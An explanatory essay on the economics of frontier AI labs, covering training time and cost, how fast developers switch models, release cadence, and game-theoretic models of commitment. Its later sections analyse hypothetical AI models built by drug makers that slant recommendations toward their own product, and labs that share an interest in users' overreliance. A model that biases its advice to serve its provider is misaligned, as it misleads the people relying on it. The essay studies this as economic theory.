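# How slow and costly training shapes competition among frontier AI labs

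## How a frontier model is made and sold, and the economic terms needed to model it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models close to the best that anyone can make at the time. The models discussed here are large language models, which read and write text and can carry out long tasks such as programming. Training one occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the lab pays for all of it before any customer uses the model. But a customer who uses one lab's model through a website or a line of code can try a rival's the same afternoon. This contrast between slow, expensive training and quick switching affects what labs charge, when they release models, how long they test them and how many labs can survive.

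In December 2026 the leading sellers are Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI, with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google DeepMind, with its Gemini series. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the research group Epoch AI put these three at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, along with Meta and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. Anthropic was then almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power, but it has been catching up. Its spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run those models without paying a lab for access.

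### From first experiments to retirement

Labs publish little about how long each stage of the work takes. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open-model releases and found that only two fully disclosed development time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does include a calendar, for a model with 32 billion weights trained at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The model is small by frontier standards and the institute gives it away, so it can illustrate how a lab makes a model but not how it sells one. The best evidence on selling comes from the papers that Anthropic filed in October and November 2026 for its stock-market listing.

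Work on a model starts with experiments. The Olmo team developed its recipe, meaning the mix of data and the training settings, on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the large one. At commercial labs, such exploration takes most of the research computing budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of that budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for trial runs, machine-generated training data and models that were never released. These estimates rely on assumed chip prices and efficiencies and have wide error bars, but even doubling the highest would leave final runs with less than half of the budget.

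A long training run then produces the base model. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. For Olmo 3, the main pass covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. A second, much shorter pass used text with more mathematics, code, and questions with answers, and a third used long documents so that the model could handle long inputs. The three passes took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips.

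A base model continues text and isn't yet a good assistant. Post-training, which took about nine more days, turned it into one. The team trained it first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. They had to repeat stages with different settings because theory gives little guidance on which will work. The same base model supported several products, including Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. After the release, the team ran the reinforcement learning for 21 more days and produced a better version, Olmo 3.1 Think, without training a new base model.

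How much computation a lab puts into each stage is partly a commercial decision. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that using more would have taken longer, and that OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of market pressure.

Labs test a model throughout its development. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated saved copies of the weights between stages, and evaluation took a larger share of the computing during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. A frontier lab also tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, before it decides on a release.

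When a lab releases a version of a model, it gives that version a name and a date and stops changing its weights. The Allen Institute put the weights of Olmo 3 online. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access in two main ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee. Software developers and companies mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs call the model, and pay by the token for both the text they send and the text the model produces. Some sales go through intermediaries. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies also sell computing power to Anthropic.

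Customers vary widely in how much they spend. Corporate users of Claude who do not write code bring in under $75 a month each on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), while about 250 customers each paid more than $10 million over twelve months. When customers pay by the token, revenue depends on how much work they give the model. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributed the company's growth partly to customers using more tokens for each task. Better models can also lower customers' bills. Claude Opus 5.5 cut what customers pay for a task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so Anthropic needs them to bring more tasks to maintain its revenue.

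New versions displace old ones quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports from the filing that models no more than six months old bring in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Eventually the lab retires a version, which means it stops serving the model and frees the chips, and the remaining users have to move to a successor or a competitor. Nobody can retire Olmo 3 this way, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

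### How long each decision binds a lab

A lab makes some of these choices years before they take effect and others the week they take effect. A choice is a commitment if others can observe it and respond before the lab can change it, so whether it is a commitment depends on how long the lab would need to reverse it.

| Decision | How long it binds | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing contracts and data centres | Years | Finding someone else to take the capacity |
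| Base model | Months | A new base run |
| Post-training | Weeks | Another round of post-training on the same base |
| Instructions and prices | Days | New text, or a new price list |

A lab needs data centres and chips before it can start a training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic told investors that shorter contracts currently cost it significantly more than comparable capacity bought for several years.

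A lab is committed to a base model for months because every version built on it inherits its strengths and gaps. Post-training can change a model's manner, its skill at particular tasks and its willingness to refuse within weeks. "Instructions" in the last row means the standing text that a lab places before each conversation, which changes the model's behavior without changing its weights.

The user's decision belongs near the bottom of such a table. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted Anthropic's compute obligations with its customers' freedom to leave at any time, and warned of heavy pressure on margins if demand slows.

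### Three kinds of cost

A fixed cost stays the same however much customers use the product. The Olmo run would have cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, whether ten people or ten million later used the model. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, here mainly the chip time and electricity to answer one more request.

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Training is a fixed cost from the start, but it becomes sunk only as the lab spends the money. The lab can save the full amount by cancelling before the run starts. Once the run is over, a lab that wants to maximize its profit from then on should ignore what it spent. Computing contracts are partly sunk. If a lab no longer needs the capacity, its sunk cost is whatever it still owes, minus what it could get by letting someone else use the chips.

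### A game with two labs and one user

Economists use game theory to study choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a Stackelberg game, which Heinrich von Stackelberg published in 1934, leaders commit first and followers choose after seeing what the leaders did. This order can lead to a different outcome than if everyone chose at the same time.

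Suppose labs A and B sell equally good old models, and one user will buy from exactly one of them at a price of 10. Each lab can train a new model at a cost of 4 or keep selling the old one at no extra cost. The old model is worth 12 to the user and the new one 15, so after paying she gains 2 from the old model or 5 from the new one. Serving her costs nothing, and if the two labs' models are equally good, she is equally likely to choose either lab.

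Suppose she has to sign with a lab before either lab decides whether to train, and she picks A. Lab A now collects 10 whatever it does, and training would cut its profit to 6. Lab B has no customer to win, so it would lose 4 by training. Neither trains, and the user gets 2.

Now let the labs move first, both at once, with the user choosing after she has seen the models. To solve such a game, start at the last stage and work back. At the last stage she buys the new model if only one lab has it, and tosses the coin otherwise. Both labs can foresee this, which gives them the following expected profits (A's first, then B's):

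| | B trains | B keeps the old model |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | 1, 1 | 6, 0 |
| **A keeps the old model** | 0, 6 | 5, 5 |

If B trains, A earns 1 by training and 0 by holding off. If B holds off, A earns 6 by training and 5 by holding off. A therefore trains in either case, and so does B, by the same reasoning. Each lab expects a profit of 1, and the user gets 5. Both labs would prefer that neither trained, but that is not an equilibrium, because either lab could raise its profit from 5 to 6 by training alone.

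The players, prices and costs are the same in both games. Letting the labs go first more than doubles the user's gain and cuts the labs' joint profit from 10 to 2. It also lowers the total gain, because the labs spend 8 on training and the model is worth only 3 more to the one user. With three users and the same training cost, the extra value would be 9 and the total would rise. In general, whether a fixed cost is worth paying depends on how many people share the result.

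The outcome also depends on the cost of training. Training raises a lab's expected revenue by 5, from half the sale to all of it if the other lab doesn't train, or from nothing to half if it does. Each lab therefore trains if training costs less than 5. At a cost of 6, neither lab would train, even with the user watching.

Working backwards also rules out an equilibrium that depends on a promise the user would break. Suppose she announces in advance that she will buy from A whatever the labs do. If the labs believe her, neither trains, and she loses nothing by choosing A because both models on offer are old. Nobody gains by changing only their own choice, so this too is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the labs move first. But if B did train, she would break her promise, because she could get 5 from B instead of 2 from A. Working backwards requires her choice to be the best one for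 every pair of models she might face, including pairs that never appear, so it excludes this equilibrium.

Moving first has this effect only because the user can see what the labs have made. If she had to choose blind, a better model could not attract her and neither lab would pay for one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, include this visibility in a Stackelberg game with many labs and many users. Each lab commits to a rule that determines how its model will reply, and each user then learns how useful each model is to her and picks the best. They let labs commit because training a model is expensive and takes much longer than a user's decision. This is a good reason to treat the weights as fixed, but a weaker one for the guardrails (added restrictions on what a model may do), which they include in the same rule, because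 a lab can rewrite a model's instructions in days.

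## How long training takes, what it costs, and how fast users switch

Labs move first only if a training run takes longer than users need to switch models. Estimates of how long runs take are based on a few dozen models. The data on users are much more detailed, but nearly all come from a single marketplace whose customers can switch more easily than most.

### The length of a training run

Epoch AI gathered training times for 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by computation at its release. Training time grew about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained for up to about 90 days. If training times grew from there at the same rate, a run would last about seven months by late 2026, though individual labs can depart from this extrapolation.

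Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that training computation was growing about fivefold a year. Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, and more and better chips contribute the rest. If runs stopped getting longer and labs did nothing to compensate, computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

### Why very long runs do not pay

A run ties the lab to the technology it had on the first day. Suppose a lab wants the best model it can have by a fixed date T. It chooses its methods and buys its chips when the run starts, and keeps both until the end. If the run lasts L years, it starts at T − L. Let technology improve at a continuous rate g. A day of training is then worth exp(g(T − L)) times what it would have been worth at date zero, and the useful computation in the whole run is proportional to

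L · exp(g(T − L)).

A longer run has more days, but each day adds less because the lab had to start earlier, with worse technology. The natural logarithm of the run's total is ln L + gT − gL. Its slope with respect to L is 1/L − g, which is zero at the best length, L = 1/g. An extra day adds more than the earlier start takes away only while the run is shorter than this. The best length doesn't depend on the deadline T, so a lab with a distant deadline should start later rather than train for longer.

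Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that the same result needs a third of the computation a year later. It also estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. Adding the logarithms gives g = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, so L is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Because both rates are uncertain, the 90 percent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The faster technology improves, the shorter the best run:

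| Algorithms, per year | Chip performance per dollar, per year | g | Best run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1.35-fold | 0.30 | 40 months |
| 2-fold | 1.35-fold | 0.99 | 12.1 months |
| 3-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| 3-fold | 1.49-fold | 1.50 | 8.0 months |
| 6-fold | 1.35-fold | 2.09 | 5.7 months |
| 9-fold | 1.35-fold | 2.50 | 4.8 months |

Epoch AI's interval for algorithms runs from twofold to sixfold, and its newer estimate for chips is 1.49. A lab that fit two years of algorithmic progress into one, for instance by using AI for much of its research, would get a ninefold improvement. Faster progress therefore shortens the time a lab is committed to a base model.

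With g at 1.40, the best run length is 8.6 months. A six-month or one-year run yields 94 percent of the maximum, and a three-month run yields 67 percent. A lab with any reason to hurry can therefore cut a couple of months from the best length and lose very little.

On current trends, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Some labs may already have reached it. An earlier version of the calculation also accounted for growing training budgets, since a lab that waits has more money to spend. If budgets grew 3.5-fold a year, the best length for a run would fall to about 4.5 months. Epoch AI now leaves budget growth out of its main estimate because a lab can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started.

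But labs do not seem to plan their runs this way. New generations of AI chips arrive every one to two years, so waiting a few months usually does not get a lab better hardware. In about 95 runs up to early 2023, labs used chips that were on average about two and a half years old, which suggests they were not waiting for the best hardware. Some developers of open models have said that progress is too hard to predict for such planning. A lab is more likely to consider how much the model is still improving, and how many customers and how much attention it would lose by releasing later.

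The formula's simplifications can also make its estimate too short or too long. If a lab can bring in better methods or more chips halfway through, starting early has less of a downside and a longer run can be worthwhile. But a lab can use its chips for something else after the run, so it could train on many more of them for a shorter time. Wanting to release early also shortens the run. The value 1/g is useful as a rough ceiling on run length, but not as a forecast of what labs do.

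The longest of those 95 runs lasted about six months, which fits under the ceiling but would fit under many others too.

### What a run costs

A long training run is a bigger commitment for a lab when it is also expensive. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.9. For GPT-4 and the first Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI currently puts the growth since 2020 at 3.5-fold a year.

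Estimates for 2026 put the cost of the largest training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, after adjusting for inflation. That is about a doubling each year, slower than either of the longer trends. The database covers only some models, so a missing costly run could explain part of the difference.

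*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also puts the cost of a training programme in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027. These figures come partly from a consultancy. Epoch AI had already forecast training runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the same cost research, so their agreement with Epoch adds less support than an independent estimate would.

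Most of these estimates include only electricity and the chips' depreciation during the run. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. If a lab pays $4 billion for one and writes it off evenly over five years, the cluster costs $800 million a year, and a six-month run on all of it costs $400 million before electricity. The lab needs ten times that amount to buy the cluster.

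Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware, 29 to 49 percent to research staff and 2 to 6 percent to energy. A lab that owns its chips therefore saves little cash besides electricity if it abandons a run halfway, but it frees several months of chip time for another run or for serving customers. The cost of continuing is what those chips and researchers could earn elsewhere, which rises when computing power is scarce.

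### The experiments before the final run

Final training runs accounted for only about 10 to 23 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs, since none of the companies published it. For total research computing spending, they used the figures MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public ($141 million and $216 million over a year) and an earlier estimate of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024.

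For the final runs, they started from the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model and converted it into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. At 25 percent utilisation, a run that needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 3.4 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $6.7 million. Denain and Wu mostly used ranges of 15 to 35 percent for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price. Across those ranges, the same run could cost between $3.6 million and $17 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to see how far the shares might move.

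Hailuo 02, a video generation model, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo family, the share of MiniMax's spending that goes to final runs drops from about 23 percent to about 12 percent, close to the shares for the other two companies. The 12 percent figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

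The estimate leaves about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's $5 billion for work other than final runs. A lab can redirect much of this work after each experiment, so it does not commit the whole sum at once. But the experiments also add time between an idea and a product. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with models released a quarter later, reasoning that labs pay for the research several months before release. A lab can change its next experiment within days of a rival's release, but a finished base model can reflect that change only after the experiments and the final run. A follower that learns from the leader which methods work may be able to skip some of the experiments.

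### How quickly developers change models

Most of the evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them by changing one line of code. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models there from January to April 2025 and looked closely at the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each model jumped at once and settled within a few weeks, although it could keep growing more slowly afterwards.

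Some new models gained users without an obvious drop in the use of competitors' models. As use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but there was no obvious change in the use of DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the two Gemini models arrived, Fradkin saw no matching fall in any of the rivals he had chosen for comparison, which he took as a sign that the Gemini models had expanded the market. Three case studies can't rule out other causes, such as a large application joining OpenRouter in the same week. Also, the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free but limited how much each developer could use it.

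Fradkin also found extensive multi-homing, the use of several providers' models at the same time. He examined two programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, and two applications for chatting with fictional characters, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc., and all four used a mix. In the programming tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. His data cover applications, not individual people, so some of the mix may come from users who each stick to one model. Even then, the application already works with several providers, so it can move traffic between them without new integration.

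Even with low switching costs, users did not all move to the cheapest or highest-scoring model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without its extended reasoning, Claude scored 60.4 percent on a programming test, compared with Gemini's 72.9 percent. Developers still used Claude more. Fradkin suggested that Claude might have strengths that the tests missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular programming tools.

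Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the speed of switching with weekly OpenRouter data that begin in February 2024. They assume that a version's share of use, s, moves gradually towards the share s* that it would have if every buyer reconsidered at once:

ln s(this week) = ρ · ln s(last week) + (1 − ρ) · ln s*.

They estimate ρ at 0.88, so each week closes 12 percent of the remaining gap, and half the gap closes in about 5.4 weeks. Suppose a rival's release lowers the share that a version can expect from 20 percent to 5 percent. The version's share would fall to 10 percent, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale, in those 5.4 weeks, and to about 8 percent after eight weeks. With a standard error of 0.02, the half-life could be as short as four weeks or as long as eight.

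Switching to a new version can take seconds because it only requires changing a line of text, but a careful buyer first has to test the version on its own work and adapt its instructions and software. Zhang and colleagues argue that buyers with heavy use recover the cost of this work within weeks, while small buyers may never find switching worthwhile. If so, five and a half weeks is an average across buyers who switch at very different speeds.

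Their data on 277 applications show the quick end of that range. A new frontier version entered an application's ten most-used models a median of one week after it reached OpenRouter, and typically in the same week for programming applications. Its share within an application peaked after about four weeks overall, three in programming and six in role-play. The change came from applications replacing older models rather than from old applications losing business to new ones.

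### The users who stay

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they started using a model and counted how many kept using it. Most groups shrank quickly. Exceptions included the users who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025. About 40 percent of each of these groups was still using the model in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no such loyal early group.

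Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, think these early users had a task that no previous model could do, and that once a model solved it, they built their software around that model and had little reason to switch. This is plausible, but retention counts alone cannot establish it, and people who adopt a model at launch may simply be more committed users. The measure also counts users as retained in any month they come back, even after a break, so it can include people who send most of their work to a competitor. Some people who had left DeepSeek's models returned after a month or more. Even in the groups with the highest retention, about 60 percent of users had left by the fifth month.

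### Companies and consumers

The OpenRouter data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the labs' own applications. Zhang and colleagues expect companies to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's developers, because they have to validate a new model before putting it into existing systems. Such procedures can delay a switch even if the contract lets the company leave at any time. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much more slowly companies switch.

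An outside event can force users to switch faster. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access. An interruption like this gives a buyer a reason to keep a second supplier ready, even if it rarely uses one. The buyer then pays to test that supplier's models in advance, which can make a later switch quicker.

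Consumers often change versions without deciding to. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, it replaced Gemini 4 Argon with the new model in the Gemini app (Constantin 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). An app's users can thus all change versions on the day of a release while staying with the same company. OpenRouter's data cannot show how quickly consumers leave one company's app for another's.

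### Four models in seven weeks

Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. The lab seems to release models faster than its customers adjust to them, since customers need more than five weeks to make half of their adjustment. Other labs have sped up too. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship releases of seven labs and found 8 from March 2023 to the end of that year, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026 alone. Segreto decided which releases counted as flagships, but the increase is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

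In early 2026, the seven labs together released a model about every eight days. The average gap between a single lab's releases was about 15 weeks in 2025 and 8 weeks in early 2026. Many of these models do not lead the field. Zhang and colleagues, who cover many more developers, found that a version in the top tenth for capability came out about eleven times a year.

A lab can release models often and still be slow to respond. The base run of the comparatively small Olmo 3 took about 47 days, so Google DeepMind could not have trained four frontier base models one after another in seven weeks. It could have made several versions from one base, or trained several bases in parallel and finished them a few weeks apart. A lab that starts a seven-month run every two months will eventually release a new base model every two months, but each will reflect choices that are at least seven months old.

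Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, another recent model, differ in ways that would fit two versions of one base model. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index and Carbon 60. Neon's price per token was 25 percent lower, and it produced about 110 tokens a second against Carbon's 57. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted the model for its lower cost as well as its ability. However, a smaller base model or better serving software could also produce a speed gain of that size, so these figures do not establish how Google made Neon.

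An earlier pair of releases shows how little time a lab has to answer a rival with a new base model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it on 16 April. OpenAI could have changed a price or a release date in those sixteen days, but it could not have planned and trained a frontier base model. It had therefore chosen what went into o3's base before it could see the finished Gemini.

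Labs are therefore slower than users when they have to change base models or the computing power behind them, at least if the users are developers who can switch easily. This is much less true of new versions of a model. The Olmo team improved its reasoning model with 21 more days of training, which is less time than OpenRouter's developers need for half of their adjustment. Labs can change instructions and prices in days, so there they usually move faster than users.

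If a large company takes six months to approve a model, its supplier will have released about three more flagships by then, at the average pace of early 2026. The company cannot follow each release, so it has to choose a supplier partly on the models it expects that supplier to release later.

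## Games in which labs commit to a model and users choose afterwards

A lab that finishes a base model is committed to it for months, and users can try the model in that time. If labs choose first and users respond, users can sometimes get as much from labs that do not share their interests as from one that does. This requires that the labs' interests differ in the right way, that users can see what each model does, and that labs do not change their models afterwards.

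### What makes a choice a commitment

A commitment has to be visible and hard to reverse. A lab that finishes a model in March and keeps it secret until June has moved before its customers, but it has not yet committed, because they cannot respond to a model they have not seen. A promise to keep a model's behavior unchanged for a year is not a commitment either if the lab can quietly swap the weights. Publishing the weights is a commitment because the lab cannot recall the copies.

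Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out what commitment is worth in a small game. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column (leader's payoff first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top gives the leader 1 more than Bottom, whichever column the follower picks. If both choose at once, the leader plays Top, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to Bottom first, the follower sees this and plays Right, and the leader gets 3. The leader does better still by committing to a lottery that picks Top with probability p. The follower prefers Right as long as p is below one half, so the leader gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which rises to 3.5 as p approaches one half. Commitment therefore raises the leader's payoff by 1.5 compared with choosing at the same time.

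The leader gains nothing by only promising to play Bottom. If the follower chose Right, the leader would get 4 from Top but only 3 from Bottom, so the follower expects Top and plays Left. The same happens if the leader hides its choice. Garrido-Merchán says that a player is not a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy.

Sellers can similarly gain from commitment if a rival sees it. Babaioff, Grofman and colleagues (2026), in *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods*, study a seller who fixes her terms before a competitor responds. She gains nothing by committing to a single price, but she can earn more by committing to a menu of lotteries, in which the buyer pays for a chance of getting the product. If both products are worth 10 to the buyer and he must visit her first, she earns 10/e, about 3.68, where ordinary price competition would leave her with zero. If the sellers choose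 their terms simultaneously, this advantage disappears in every equilibrium where neither picks terms at random. AI labs sell mostly from price lists they can rewrite in days, so they have little of this kind of commitment.

### Many providers and one user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, model AI providers that want to influence what a user does. She has to choose an action a, such as which drug to prescribe, and the best action depends on a fact y that she does not know. The providers' models have information about y, and she may have some of her own. Her utility is u(a, y). Provider i has a utility Uᵢ(a, y), which depends on what she does but not on whether she used its model to decide. The game runs as follows:

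1. All providers simultaneously choose a conversation rule, which determines how their model will reply at any point in any conversation.
2. The user observes the rules and decides how to use the models.
3. She talks to the models, works out what their answers imply about y, and acts.

A conversation rule represents one version of a model with fixed weights. In the many-user game introduced earlier, from a follow-up by Collina and colleagues, providers also move before users, because training "happens on a longer time-frame than user decisions". Solving for the user's response first reduces the problem to a game among the providers, and the question is how well the user does in that game's Nash equilibria.

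The benchmark is V*, the utility she would get from a single provider whose interests were identical to hers. To get close to V* she needs the providers to satisfy a market alignment condition. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and summing to one, and a constant c such that for every action and every fact

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the providers' interests has to match the user's interests to within a small error ε, apart from a constant. No single provider's interests have to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

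### Two drug makers compete for a doctor

Medical models made by drug companies can satisfy the condition exactly. Each company wants patients to get well but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. Collina and colleagues give this example without numbers, so suppose that half of a doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B, and she cannot tell which patients need which drug. The right drug is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. The companies value patients' health as she does, but each gains another 8 when she prescribes its own drug.

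| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Maker A | Maker B | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| A | B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| B | A | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

Each maker prefers its own drug for every patient, so both are badly misaligned with the doctor. But the average of their utilities always equals her utility plus 4, so the condition holds with weights of one half, c = −4 and ε = 0.

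If A were the only maker, its model would always recommend drug A. The doctor would average 7, no better than prescribing blind, and A would average 15. Now let B compete, and let the doctor use whichever model serves her better. B can win her by recommending drug A to a few of the patients who need it. A can then win her back by being slightly more honest than B. Let q be the share of patients needing the rival's drug for whom the winning model recommends it:

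| q | Doctor | Winning maker | Losing maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

As long as q is below 1, the losing maker gains by offering a slightly more honest model. The bidding stops only when the winning model always names the right drug and the doctor gets 10, which is V*.

### Why some provider always gains by serving the user

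The general proof follows the same logic. Suppose that the user compares all the models and then uses only one, and that in some equilibrium she gets less than V* − 2ε.

1. Any provider could switch to the rule that serves her best. She would choose that provider, because its rule now gives her V*. She would also act in the same way whichever provider had switched.
2. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching. Each provider's average utility under the best rule is therefore no higher than its average utility in the equilibrium.
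3. Multiply each of these inequalities by the provider's weight wᵢ and add them up. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is no higher under the best rule than in the equilibrium.
4. By the market alignment condition, this weighted average is within ε of the user's own utility minus c. Under the best rule it is at least V* − c − ε. In the equilibrium it is at most her equilibrium utility − c + ε.
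5. So V* − c − ε is no more than her equilibrium utility − c + ε, and she gets at least V* − 2ε. This contradicts the assumption that she gets less.

The argument works because the providers' weighted average interest is close to the user's. If she did badly, a rule that served her better would raise that average, so at least one provider would gain by offering it.

This result fails if the providers share a bias. Suppose a third of the patients need no drug, and both makers gain 8 from any prescription, whichever of them made the drug. When a patient needs nothing, each maker gets 4 + 8 = 12 if the doctor prescribes a drug and 10 if the model honestly recommends none. Both makers can then offer models that name the right drug for patients who need one and a random drug for those who don't. The doctor gets 8 on average instead of 10, and neither maker gains by offering her a better model.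 Competition can remove biases that differ between labs, but if every lab gained from users relying too much on AI, none would have a reason to correct that overreliance.

Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults every provider before she acts. They need the extra assumption that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action possible with all the available information. She would then take that action whoever told her about it, so it again doesn't matter which provider offers the best rule.

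Another result covers a less strategic user, who reports her honest estimates in every round of conversation and then tends to choose actions that look better, though not always the best one. If her information and the models' information overlap more than they complement each other, she also ends up close to the best possible outcome. But this bound tightens extremely slowly as conversations get longer. With two possible actions and ε = 0, the formula guarantees a loss below 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, only after more than 10²⁴ rounds. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The result for a user who picks one provider is the most useful of the three, because it needs no assumption about how information is divided between the user and the models.

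### Commitment without competition

Commitment by itself can leave the user no better off than having no information. Garrido-Merchán works through an example in which a judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when the chance of guilt is at least one half. A prosecutor who wants convictions commits in advance to a method of investigation. The prosecutor's best method reports guilt for all guilty defendants and three sevenths of innocent ones. A report of guilt is then correct half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants. She is right in 70 percent of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

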